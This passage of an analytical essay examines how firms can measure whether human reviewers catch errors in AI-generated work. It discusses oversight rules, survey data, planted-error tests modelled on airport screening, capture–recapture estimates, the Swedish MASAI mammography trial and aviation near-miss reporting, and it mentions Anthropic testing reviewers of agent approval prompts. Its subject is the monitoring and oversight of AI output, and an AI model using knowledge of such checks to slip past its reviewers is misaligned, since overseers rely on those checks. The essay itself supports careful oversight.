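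Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Most of the work discussed so far, including consultancy reports and ordinary software, will usually fall outside the high-risk rules.

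Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a significant decision about a person needs extra safeguards if no human was meaningfully involved. In guidance that predates the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office expects reviewers to weigh the AI's recommendation against other information and to have the authority and competence to reject it. If reviewers routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they assessed its output, the regulator may treat the decisions as fully automated.

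The EU's highest court reached a similar conclusion in December 2023, in a case about a German credit-scoring company. It ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The court was interpreting data protection law and didn't examine how carefully anyone had read the scores, though BCG calls the case a textbook example of automation bias.

Neither Article 14 nor the British guidance specifies how deep a review must be, whether through a minimum time per case, a share of outputs to check, a limit on a reviewer's workload or a detection rate to reach. Article 14 comes closest to setting a number in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU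 AI Act* (2026), the postponement gives the EU's standards committee time to publish compliance standards, which may be more specific.

The rules' vagueness about review time is partly reasonable, since an asylum claim may need far more than five minutes and a spam filter's decision far less. But a firm could give each reviewer 300 cases a day and keep tidy records of their training and authority, and a regulator would have to argue from the general wording that such oversight wasn't effective.

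### How often people check

Surveys suggest that some firms have no AI policies and that others are laxer in practice than their policies require. In Compliance Week's *AI & Compliance Survey 2026* (2026), more than 83% of 193 compliance, ethics, risk and audit leaders reported that their organisations used AI tools, but only about 25% reported a strong framework for governing them. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, reports an EY survey in which 47% of AI decision-makers knew that their own organisation had bypassed its governance process to deploy AI faster.

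Questions about checking itself get similar answers:

- In a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, published in 2025, 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it.
- In McKinsey's survey published in March 2025, 27% of respondents at organisations using generative AI said that employees reviewed all of its output before use. About as many said that they reviewed a fifth or less.
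- In a survey of developers published in January 2026 by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

These answers don't show that people check too little. Someone who asks a chatbot to reword a lunch invitation is right not to evaluate the result closely, but would still be among the 66% in the Melbourne survey. The surveys also rely on what people remember and are willing to admit.

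In one survey, compliance teams that skip checks on AI output were nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine, according to *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (Hodge, November 2026). The figure comes from Enhesa, which sells regulatory information and expert advice to such teams. *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it* (Wright, October 2026) covered the same survey.

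*Compliance teams risk fines when skipping AI checks* (Catugal, 2026) describes an Enhesa survey of 273 senior decision-makers in compliance and related fields at companies with at least 5,000 employees. The survey found that 40% of teams always or often acted on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review. Among teams that skipped verification entirely, 37% reported a fine, compared with 13% of other teams.

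Catugal doesn't give the size of each group. If the two groups cover everyone, the overall fine rate of 21% implies that about 90 teams skipped verification, and chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap between groups of that size. The difference is probably real, but skipping the checks may not have caused it.

An overloaded team might skip checks and also miss deadlines, then be fined for the missed deadlines. A team that uses AI for more of its work has more chances to be fined, however carefully it checks each piece. The survey also took place at a single point in time, so some fines may predate the teams' current checking habits. This could hide part of the benefit of review, because a team that started checking everything after a fine would count as a careful team with a fine.

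The question may have widened the gap. Catugal describes the 21% as teams that named fines as a consequence of "unverified or incorrect AI output". If the comparison uses the same answers, a team that verifies everything can report such a fine only when its review fails, and its fines for other reasons don't count.

In the same survey, 82% of teams that had entered sensitive material into personal AI tools reported some negative outcome, compared with 9% of teams that had entered none. This difference is much larger than the one for skipping checks. But pasting a chemical formula into a personal chatbot doesn't make a regulatory filing wrong. More likely, teams that are careless in one way are careless in others, or people who admit one lapse in a survey are more willing to admit another. Either explanation could also account for much of the difference in fines.

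### When a reviewer makes the work worse

Adding a reviewer can make work worse, although the case for more review usually assumes otherwise. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to worsen the result when the AI was better.

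In a small trial that fits this pattern, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone, using prompts the researchers wrote, scored about 92%. The doctors were using the chatbot as an aid rather than reviewing a finished diagnosis, but they had a better answer available and often didn't use it.

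Deciding whether to override an algorithm is similar to reviewing AI-assisted work. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. When overruling it, 90% of the judges predicted misconduct less accurately than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% outperformed it. Judges may have had aims besides preventing misconduct, so some overrides that look bad on this measure may not have been mistakes.

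The radiologists in the World Economic Forum's example did much better when they overruled their tool. They could look at the scan themselves and see what the tool had missed. A judge has a file and a short hearing, and may never learn how a released defendant behaved. Reviewers seem more likely to help when they have evidence the AI lacked or misread, and when they find out whether they were right.

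For yes-or-no decisions, overrides improve results overall only if the reviewer is right in more than half of their disagreements with the AI. The radiologists were right in about 90% of their 640 disagreements, so they fixed about 576 results and spoiled about 64. If they had been right in only 40%, they would have fixed 256 and spoiled 384, and the hospital would have had more correct results by keeping the AI's answers.

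Lijo's formulas leave out the errors that reviewers introduce into sound drafts, an omission that matters more as the AI improves. In the base example, with an error rate of 10%, the best check saves about 42 minutes per draft. Reviewers would cancel that saving by introducing an error into about one sound draft in 13, if each error takes up the usual 600 minutes. At an error rate of 2%, the best check saves only two and a half minutes, and an error introduced into one sound draft in 230 is enough to cancel it. A firm with a good AI can reduce this risk by asking reviewers to cite a source for each correction, because a second person can check a source much faster than a whole draft.

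## How the value of review can be measured before an incident

A firm can't tell whether its reviewers fix more errors than they miss or introduce unless it measures their work. A milder version of the popular claim is that people notice the value of review mainly after a major incident. That could be because nothing else reveals the value, or because firms rarely use the methods that would. Several such methods exist, and most predate AI-assisted work.

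### Planting known errors

Airport security has much the same problem as review of a good AI. Real bombs and guns hardly ever turn up in cabin bags, so years can pass before anyone notices that a screener has stopped looking properly. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes a US Federal Aviation Administration system that addresses this by showing screeners fictional images of items such as guns among the real luggage and recording their responses.

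Many airports now use this technique, known as threat image projection. The system typically adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon to between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was projected. If it was, the screener looks at the bag again without the image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. The share of projected weapons a screener finds is an estimate of their detection rate. The projected weapons also give screeners something to find, which should counter the tendency to miss rare items.

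In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) tested whether the scores reflect how well screeners find real prohibited items. They used four years of records from one European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million projected images. They compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

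Screeners found 79% of the real items, less than their average score on projected ones. A screener who finds 90% of projected weapons will therefore probably find fewer than 90% of real ones. Scores also rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images.

Some projected weapons are easy to spot because they look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta et al., 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images. In 34% of the images, the weapon was in an odd position, such as partly inside a solid object, or in a place where nobody would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. This was much more common for loose items in a tray (65%) than for bags (8%).

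### Planting errors in AI drafts

A firm can plant errors in AI drafts in the same way. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on research papers, includes examples that would suit a business report, such as a figure changed in the introduction to contradict the results, or a modest claim inflated beyond what the evidence supports.

Suppose a firm plants 50 errors in 1,000 drafts. It keeps a list of them so that it can remove any that reviewers miss before the drafts go out. The reviewers find 35 of the 50 seeded errors, or 70%, and also find 28 real ones. If they find real errors at the same rate, the drafts contained about

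28 ÷ 0.7 = 40

real errors, and about 12 escaped.

The firm can also use this result to estimate the value of the review. By Lijo's detection curve, a reviewer finds 70% of errors in about six minutes per draft, so reviewing the 1,000 drafts took about 100 hours. If each error found saves 590 minutes, as in the base example, finding the 28 real errors saved about 275 hours. The firm could calculate this as soon as the review was finished, without waiting for an incident.

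The estimate of 12 escapes is rough. Finding 35 of 50 seeded errors is consistent with a true detection rate from about 56% to 81%. Luck also affects how many real errors reviewers find. Given both uncertainties, the number of escapes could plausibly be from about 4 to 26. Seeding 200 errors would narrow the range for the detection rate to about 63% to 76%, but the estimate of escapes would still depend on a few dozen real errors.

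The assumption that real errors are as easy to find as seeded ones matters more. If reviewers find 70% of seeded errors but only half of real ones, the drafts contained 56 real errors and reviewers missed 28 of them, more than twice the estimate. The airport results suggest that the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

Even realistic planted errors can give a misleading result if the mix of error types differs from the mix in real work. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the AI reviewer GPT-5.5 caught 80% of one type of error planted in astrophysics papers and 22% of another. A firm that planted mostly the easier type could report a detection rate of nearly 80% while missing most of its real errors. It would do better to copy errors that clients found after release. Errors that its own reviewers caught would make the test too easy, because those are the ones they are good at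 finding.

Planting errors may also change how people review. In the example, it raises the number of errors from 40 to 90 per 1,000 drafts, and people search longer when they expect to find more. A firm that always plants errors benefits from that extra attention. A firm that plants them for only one month of the year may measure better performance than its reviewers achieve in the other eleven.

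### When reviewers find very little

A reviewer who finds almost nothing may have a very good AI or may not be looking. Seeded errors can distinguish these cases, as the last two rows show:

| Real errors found | Seeded errors found | Estimated real errors | Estimated escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 35 of 50 | 40 | 12 |
| 2 | 35 of 50 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 of 50 | 33 | 31 |

The review in the second row works, but the AI makes so few errors that the firm could probably shorten it. The reviewers in the third row found just as many real errors, but the firm would be wrong to conclude that the AI is reliable. The figures in that row are very uncertain because they depend on so few catches, but the detection rate is clearly very low. Anthropic used planted commands in this way before it replaced most of its approval prompts.

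An easier test compares how often reviewers change the AI's work with how often the AI is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing, even if the process document describes the work as review. If the AI errs in 4% of drafts, the chance that 100 drafts in a row are all sound is less than 2%, so a reviewer who approves 100 without a change has almost certainly missed something. The test needs a separate estimate of the error rate, and a reviewer can pass it by changing the wrong things. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) therefore recommends checking the quality of overrides and whether reviewers could change the outcome.

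### Comparing two reviewers

If two people review the same work separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of what both missed. Suppose one finds 20 errors in a long report and the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20 errors, or half. If that person finds half of all errors and found 15, the report has about 30. The general formula is

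total errors ≈ a × b ÷ c = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

where a and b are the numbers each reviewer found and c is the number both found. Together they found 25, so about five remain.

Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, credits the mathematician George Pólya with suggesting this calculation for proofreaders in 1975. Biologists had long used it, under the name capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish or birds. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), which applies it to searches for scientific papers, warns that the simple estimate doesn't show how accurate it is. For the 30 errors in the example, one standard method gives a 95% range of roughly 26 to 42.

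The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every error is equally easy to find, but some errors are much harder to find than others. Suppose a report has 10 obvious errors, which both reviewers find, and 32 subtle ones, of which each reviewer finds a quarter at random. Each will find about 18 errors, with about 12 in common, and the formula gives a total of 27. Since the reviewers have found 24 between them, they will believe that three remain, when the actual number is 18.

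Software engineers began using capture–recapture in 1992 to decide whether to inspect a document again. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam concluded that the method underestimates the remaining faults because software work doesn't fully meet its assumptions. They proposed a correction based on past experience. Few firms will assign four people to read the same report, but *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the underestimates were substantial.

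The formula can also greatly overestimate the number of errors if one reviewer checks the figures and the other checks the citations, because they will have few findings in common. But when both reviewers read everything, the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. The method is therefore better at showing that review misses many errors than at showing that it misses few.

The independence that the formula needs is also easy to lose with AI-assisted work. If both reviewers start from the same automated review, they will tend to look at the places it mentions and overlook the same faults elsewhere. Their findings will then overlap heavily, and the estimate of missed faults will be too low. A firm can avoid this by giving each reviewer only the draft and its sources. Having two people review everything would double the hours, so it makes more sense to do this with a sample.

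### Withdrawing some of the review

The most direct way to find out what a check contributes is to remove part of it for a randomly chosen share of the work and compare the results. Sweden's MASAI trial did this with the second reading of mammograms.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describes the design in detail. In the AI-supported group, risk scores ran from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of mammograms would get each score, and only those with a score of 10 had two readings. The software marked suspicious areas only for scores of 8 and above, and radiologists were instructed to read the images themselves before looking at the marks.

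Sixteen radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. They knew which group they were reading and could see the risk scores, so they may have read the two groups differently. The researchers checked for harm after the first 80,000 women and found that cancer detection hadn't fallen.

Hernström and colleagues reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported what happened over the next two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next:

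| | AI-supported | Usual double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Some interval cancers grow after the mammogram, so the rate only approximates the share of existing cancers that screening found. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers probably would not otherwise have been found in that time. Finding them early may still have helped, though a few might never have caused harm.

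Before seeing the results, the researchers decided that the change would be acceptable if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial passed this test fairly narrowly. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the lead author, Jessie Gommers, as saying the trial was "not powered to show superiority".

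This is good evidence that an organisation can safely reduce a particular kind of review. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already begun to use the method. They reconsidered how many radiologists should read each mammogram without needing a scandal about missed cancers first. The trial did not test whether one reading is enough without AI.

A firm could run a smaller trial by randomly choosing 500 drafts for review and another 500 to skip it. Auditors who didn't know which drafts had been reviewed would then check them all. If 4% of drafts contain an error and review cuts this to 1.2%, as in the seeded example, the firm would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the auditors worked before release, the errors they found in unreviewed drafts would never reach a client, whereas doctors had to wait two years to learn which cancers they had missed.

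At half an hour each, the audits would take about 500 hours, far more than the review saves on those drafts. The trial would be worth doing only if the firm applied the result to many thousands of later drafts. Planting 50 errors would take perhaps ten hours, so most firms should probably start with that.

### Recording catches and near misses

Reviewers can also record the errors they find. The best-known system for recording near misses is in aviation, although it was created only after a crash.

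On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* adds that people had raised the need for a national incident system in 1958.

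This history closely fits the popular claim. People had recognised the need for a reporting system for 16 years, and a near miss six weeks before the crash had shown what one could do, but the government acted only after the disaster. Since the Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, however, it has collected warnings without needing another crash to prompt them.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others voluntarily report incidents to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that NASA runs the system because the Federal Aviation Administration recognised that people wouldn't trust one run by the agency that punishes them. Two analysts look at each report within five working days, and staff remove anything that could identify the sender. If a report describes a hazard, NASA can alert whoever can fix it. After a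 2023 alert about taxiway markings at Los Angeles, for example, the airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge.

People also have a legal reason to report. The aviation agency will not fine them or suspend their licence for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days and have no other violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

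By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. These totals don't measure how many accidents it prevented, which NASA calls "unknowable". The number of reports doesn't measure danger either. It has risen from about 400 a month in the early days to more than 10,000, but flying hasn't become 25 times as dangerous. People are evidently more willing to report, and more of them are flying.

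*Measuring AI R&amp;D Automation* proposes something similar for companies that use AI to develop AI, though it would cover ordinary defects as well as near misses. For a random sample of AI-generated work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments, a company would record:

- whether a person reviewed it, how, and how much AI helped with the review
- what defects it had and how severe they were
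- when someone found each defect: during review, after review but before use, or after it was in use

The company could then compare the defects in work that had received different levels of review. It would have to account for the fact that the riskiest work gets the most review.

The record would also leave out errors that nobody finds. In the seeded example, reviewers found 28 real errors and missed 12. If five of those 12 were found later, the log would contain 33 errors, and the firm would calculate a detection rate of 85% when the true rate was 70%. *Measuring AI R&amp;D Automation* adds that later checks may be better at catching human errors than AI ones, which would make the AI's work look better than it is.

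A log of errors is the easiest way to show managers what they are paying for, especially if it records whether each error was found by a check or by luck.

### Why few firms do this

Firms publish hardly any results of this kind. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that there is little data on how often human review misses errors introduced by AI. Outside research doesn't fill the gap because it consists mostly of conceptual arguments and controlled studies of artificial tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Some firms may measure their review and keep the results private, but there is little sign that many do.

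The effort required is part of the explanation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* rates its defect record as the most laborious of its proposals for tracking oversight. The company has to agree on what counts as a defect and keep track of which parts of a document AI wrote. Unfamiliarity may also matter. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found many studies evaluating the method but still saw a need for experience of using it in practice. Effort is a weaker reason for not planting errors, since ten hours of preparation is little compared with 100 hours of review.

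Liability may be a bigger obstacle. A firm that measures its review may produce a document stating that its reviewers miss, say, 30% of errors, and a client suing over a wrong figure would want to see it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* rates its defect record as moderately to highly sensitive because it could reveal poor oversight. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* rule reduced this problem in aviation by barring the agency from using the program's reports to punish anyone, except for accidents and crimes. Ordinary firms usually have no such protection. But keeping no records is also risky, at least under the British guidance on automated decisions.

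Reviewers may also dislike being tested because the results can have consequences for them. European rules require extra training for airport screeners who score too low, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores. Buser and colleagues found that rough comparisons between groups required about 100 projected images per screener. Scores with consequences for individuals need to be more reliable, which required 214 images on average. In the last six months of their data, it required 324, and 82% of screeners hadn't seen that many.

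An office reviewer who gets five seeded errors a month would need more than three years to reach 214. If a firm ranked its reviewers after a few months, the ranking would mostly reflect luck, and the reviewers would be right to object. The firm can avoid this by combining the results and reporting one detection rate for the team, which is also the figure it needs to decide how much to review.

Measurement is possible despite these obstacles. Firms tend to notice the value of reviewing for common errors mainly after a major incident, but they could measure it within a few weeks.

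### Catastrophes too rare to count

The claim that the value of review is noticed only after a major incident is stronger for errors that are very rare and very harmful. The value of checking a draft for such an error is the chance that the draft contains one, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer finds it and by the harm it would do. A firm can estimate the reviewer's chance of finding it by planting harmless copies of such errors in drafts, as airports test screeners with fake guns, but this doesn't measure how often the AI makes them.

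Suppose reviewers find 70% of ruinous errors in a six-minute check, and each ruinous error loses the firm 1,000 hours. If one draft in 1,000 contains such an error, the check saves an average of 42 minutes per draft. If only one in 100,000 does, the check saves about 25 seconds. The check saves at least as much time as it takes if at least one draft in about 7,000 contains such an error.

By the rule Lijo uses for clean audits, a firm would have to audit about 21,000 drafts without finding a ruinous error to show that the rate is lower than that. If it audited every draft, this would take five months at 1,000 drafts a week and 135 years at three a week. In either case, the AI would probably change before the firm finished.

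Trials have the same limit. The Swedish researchers needed about 100,000 women to rule out a 20% rise in an outcome that affected fewer than two in every 1,000. For a harm a hundred times rarer, they would have needed about ten million. Near-miss reports can give earlier warning, but only of the kinds of disaster that near misses tend to precede.

For these errors, a firm has to rely on judgment, lessons from other firms' failures, and safeguards that don't depend on anyone paying attention. It can still plant ruinous errors to test whether its reviewers would notice a real one. If they miss nearly all the planted errors, the review offers little protection, however rare the real ones are.
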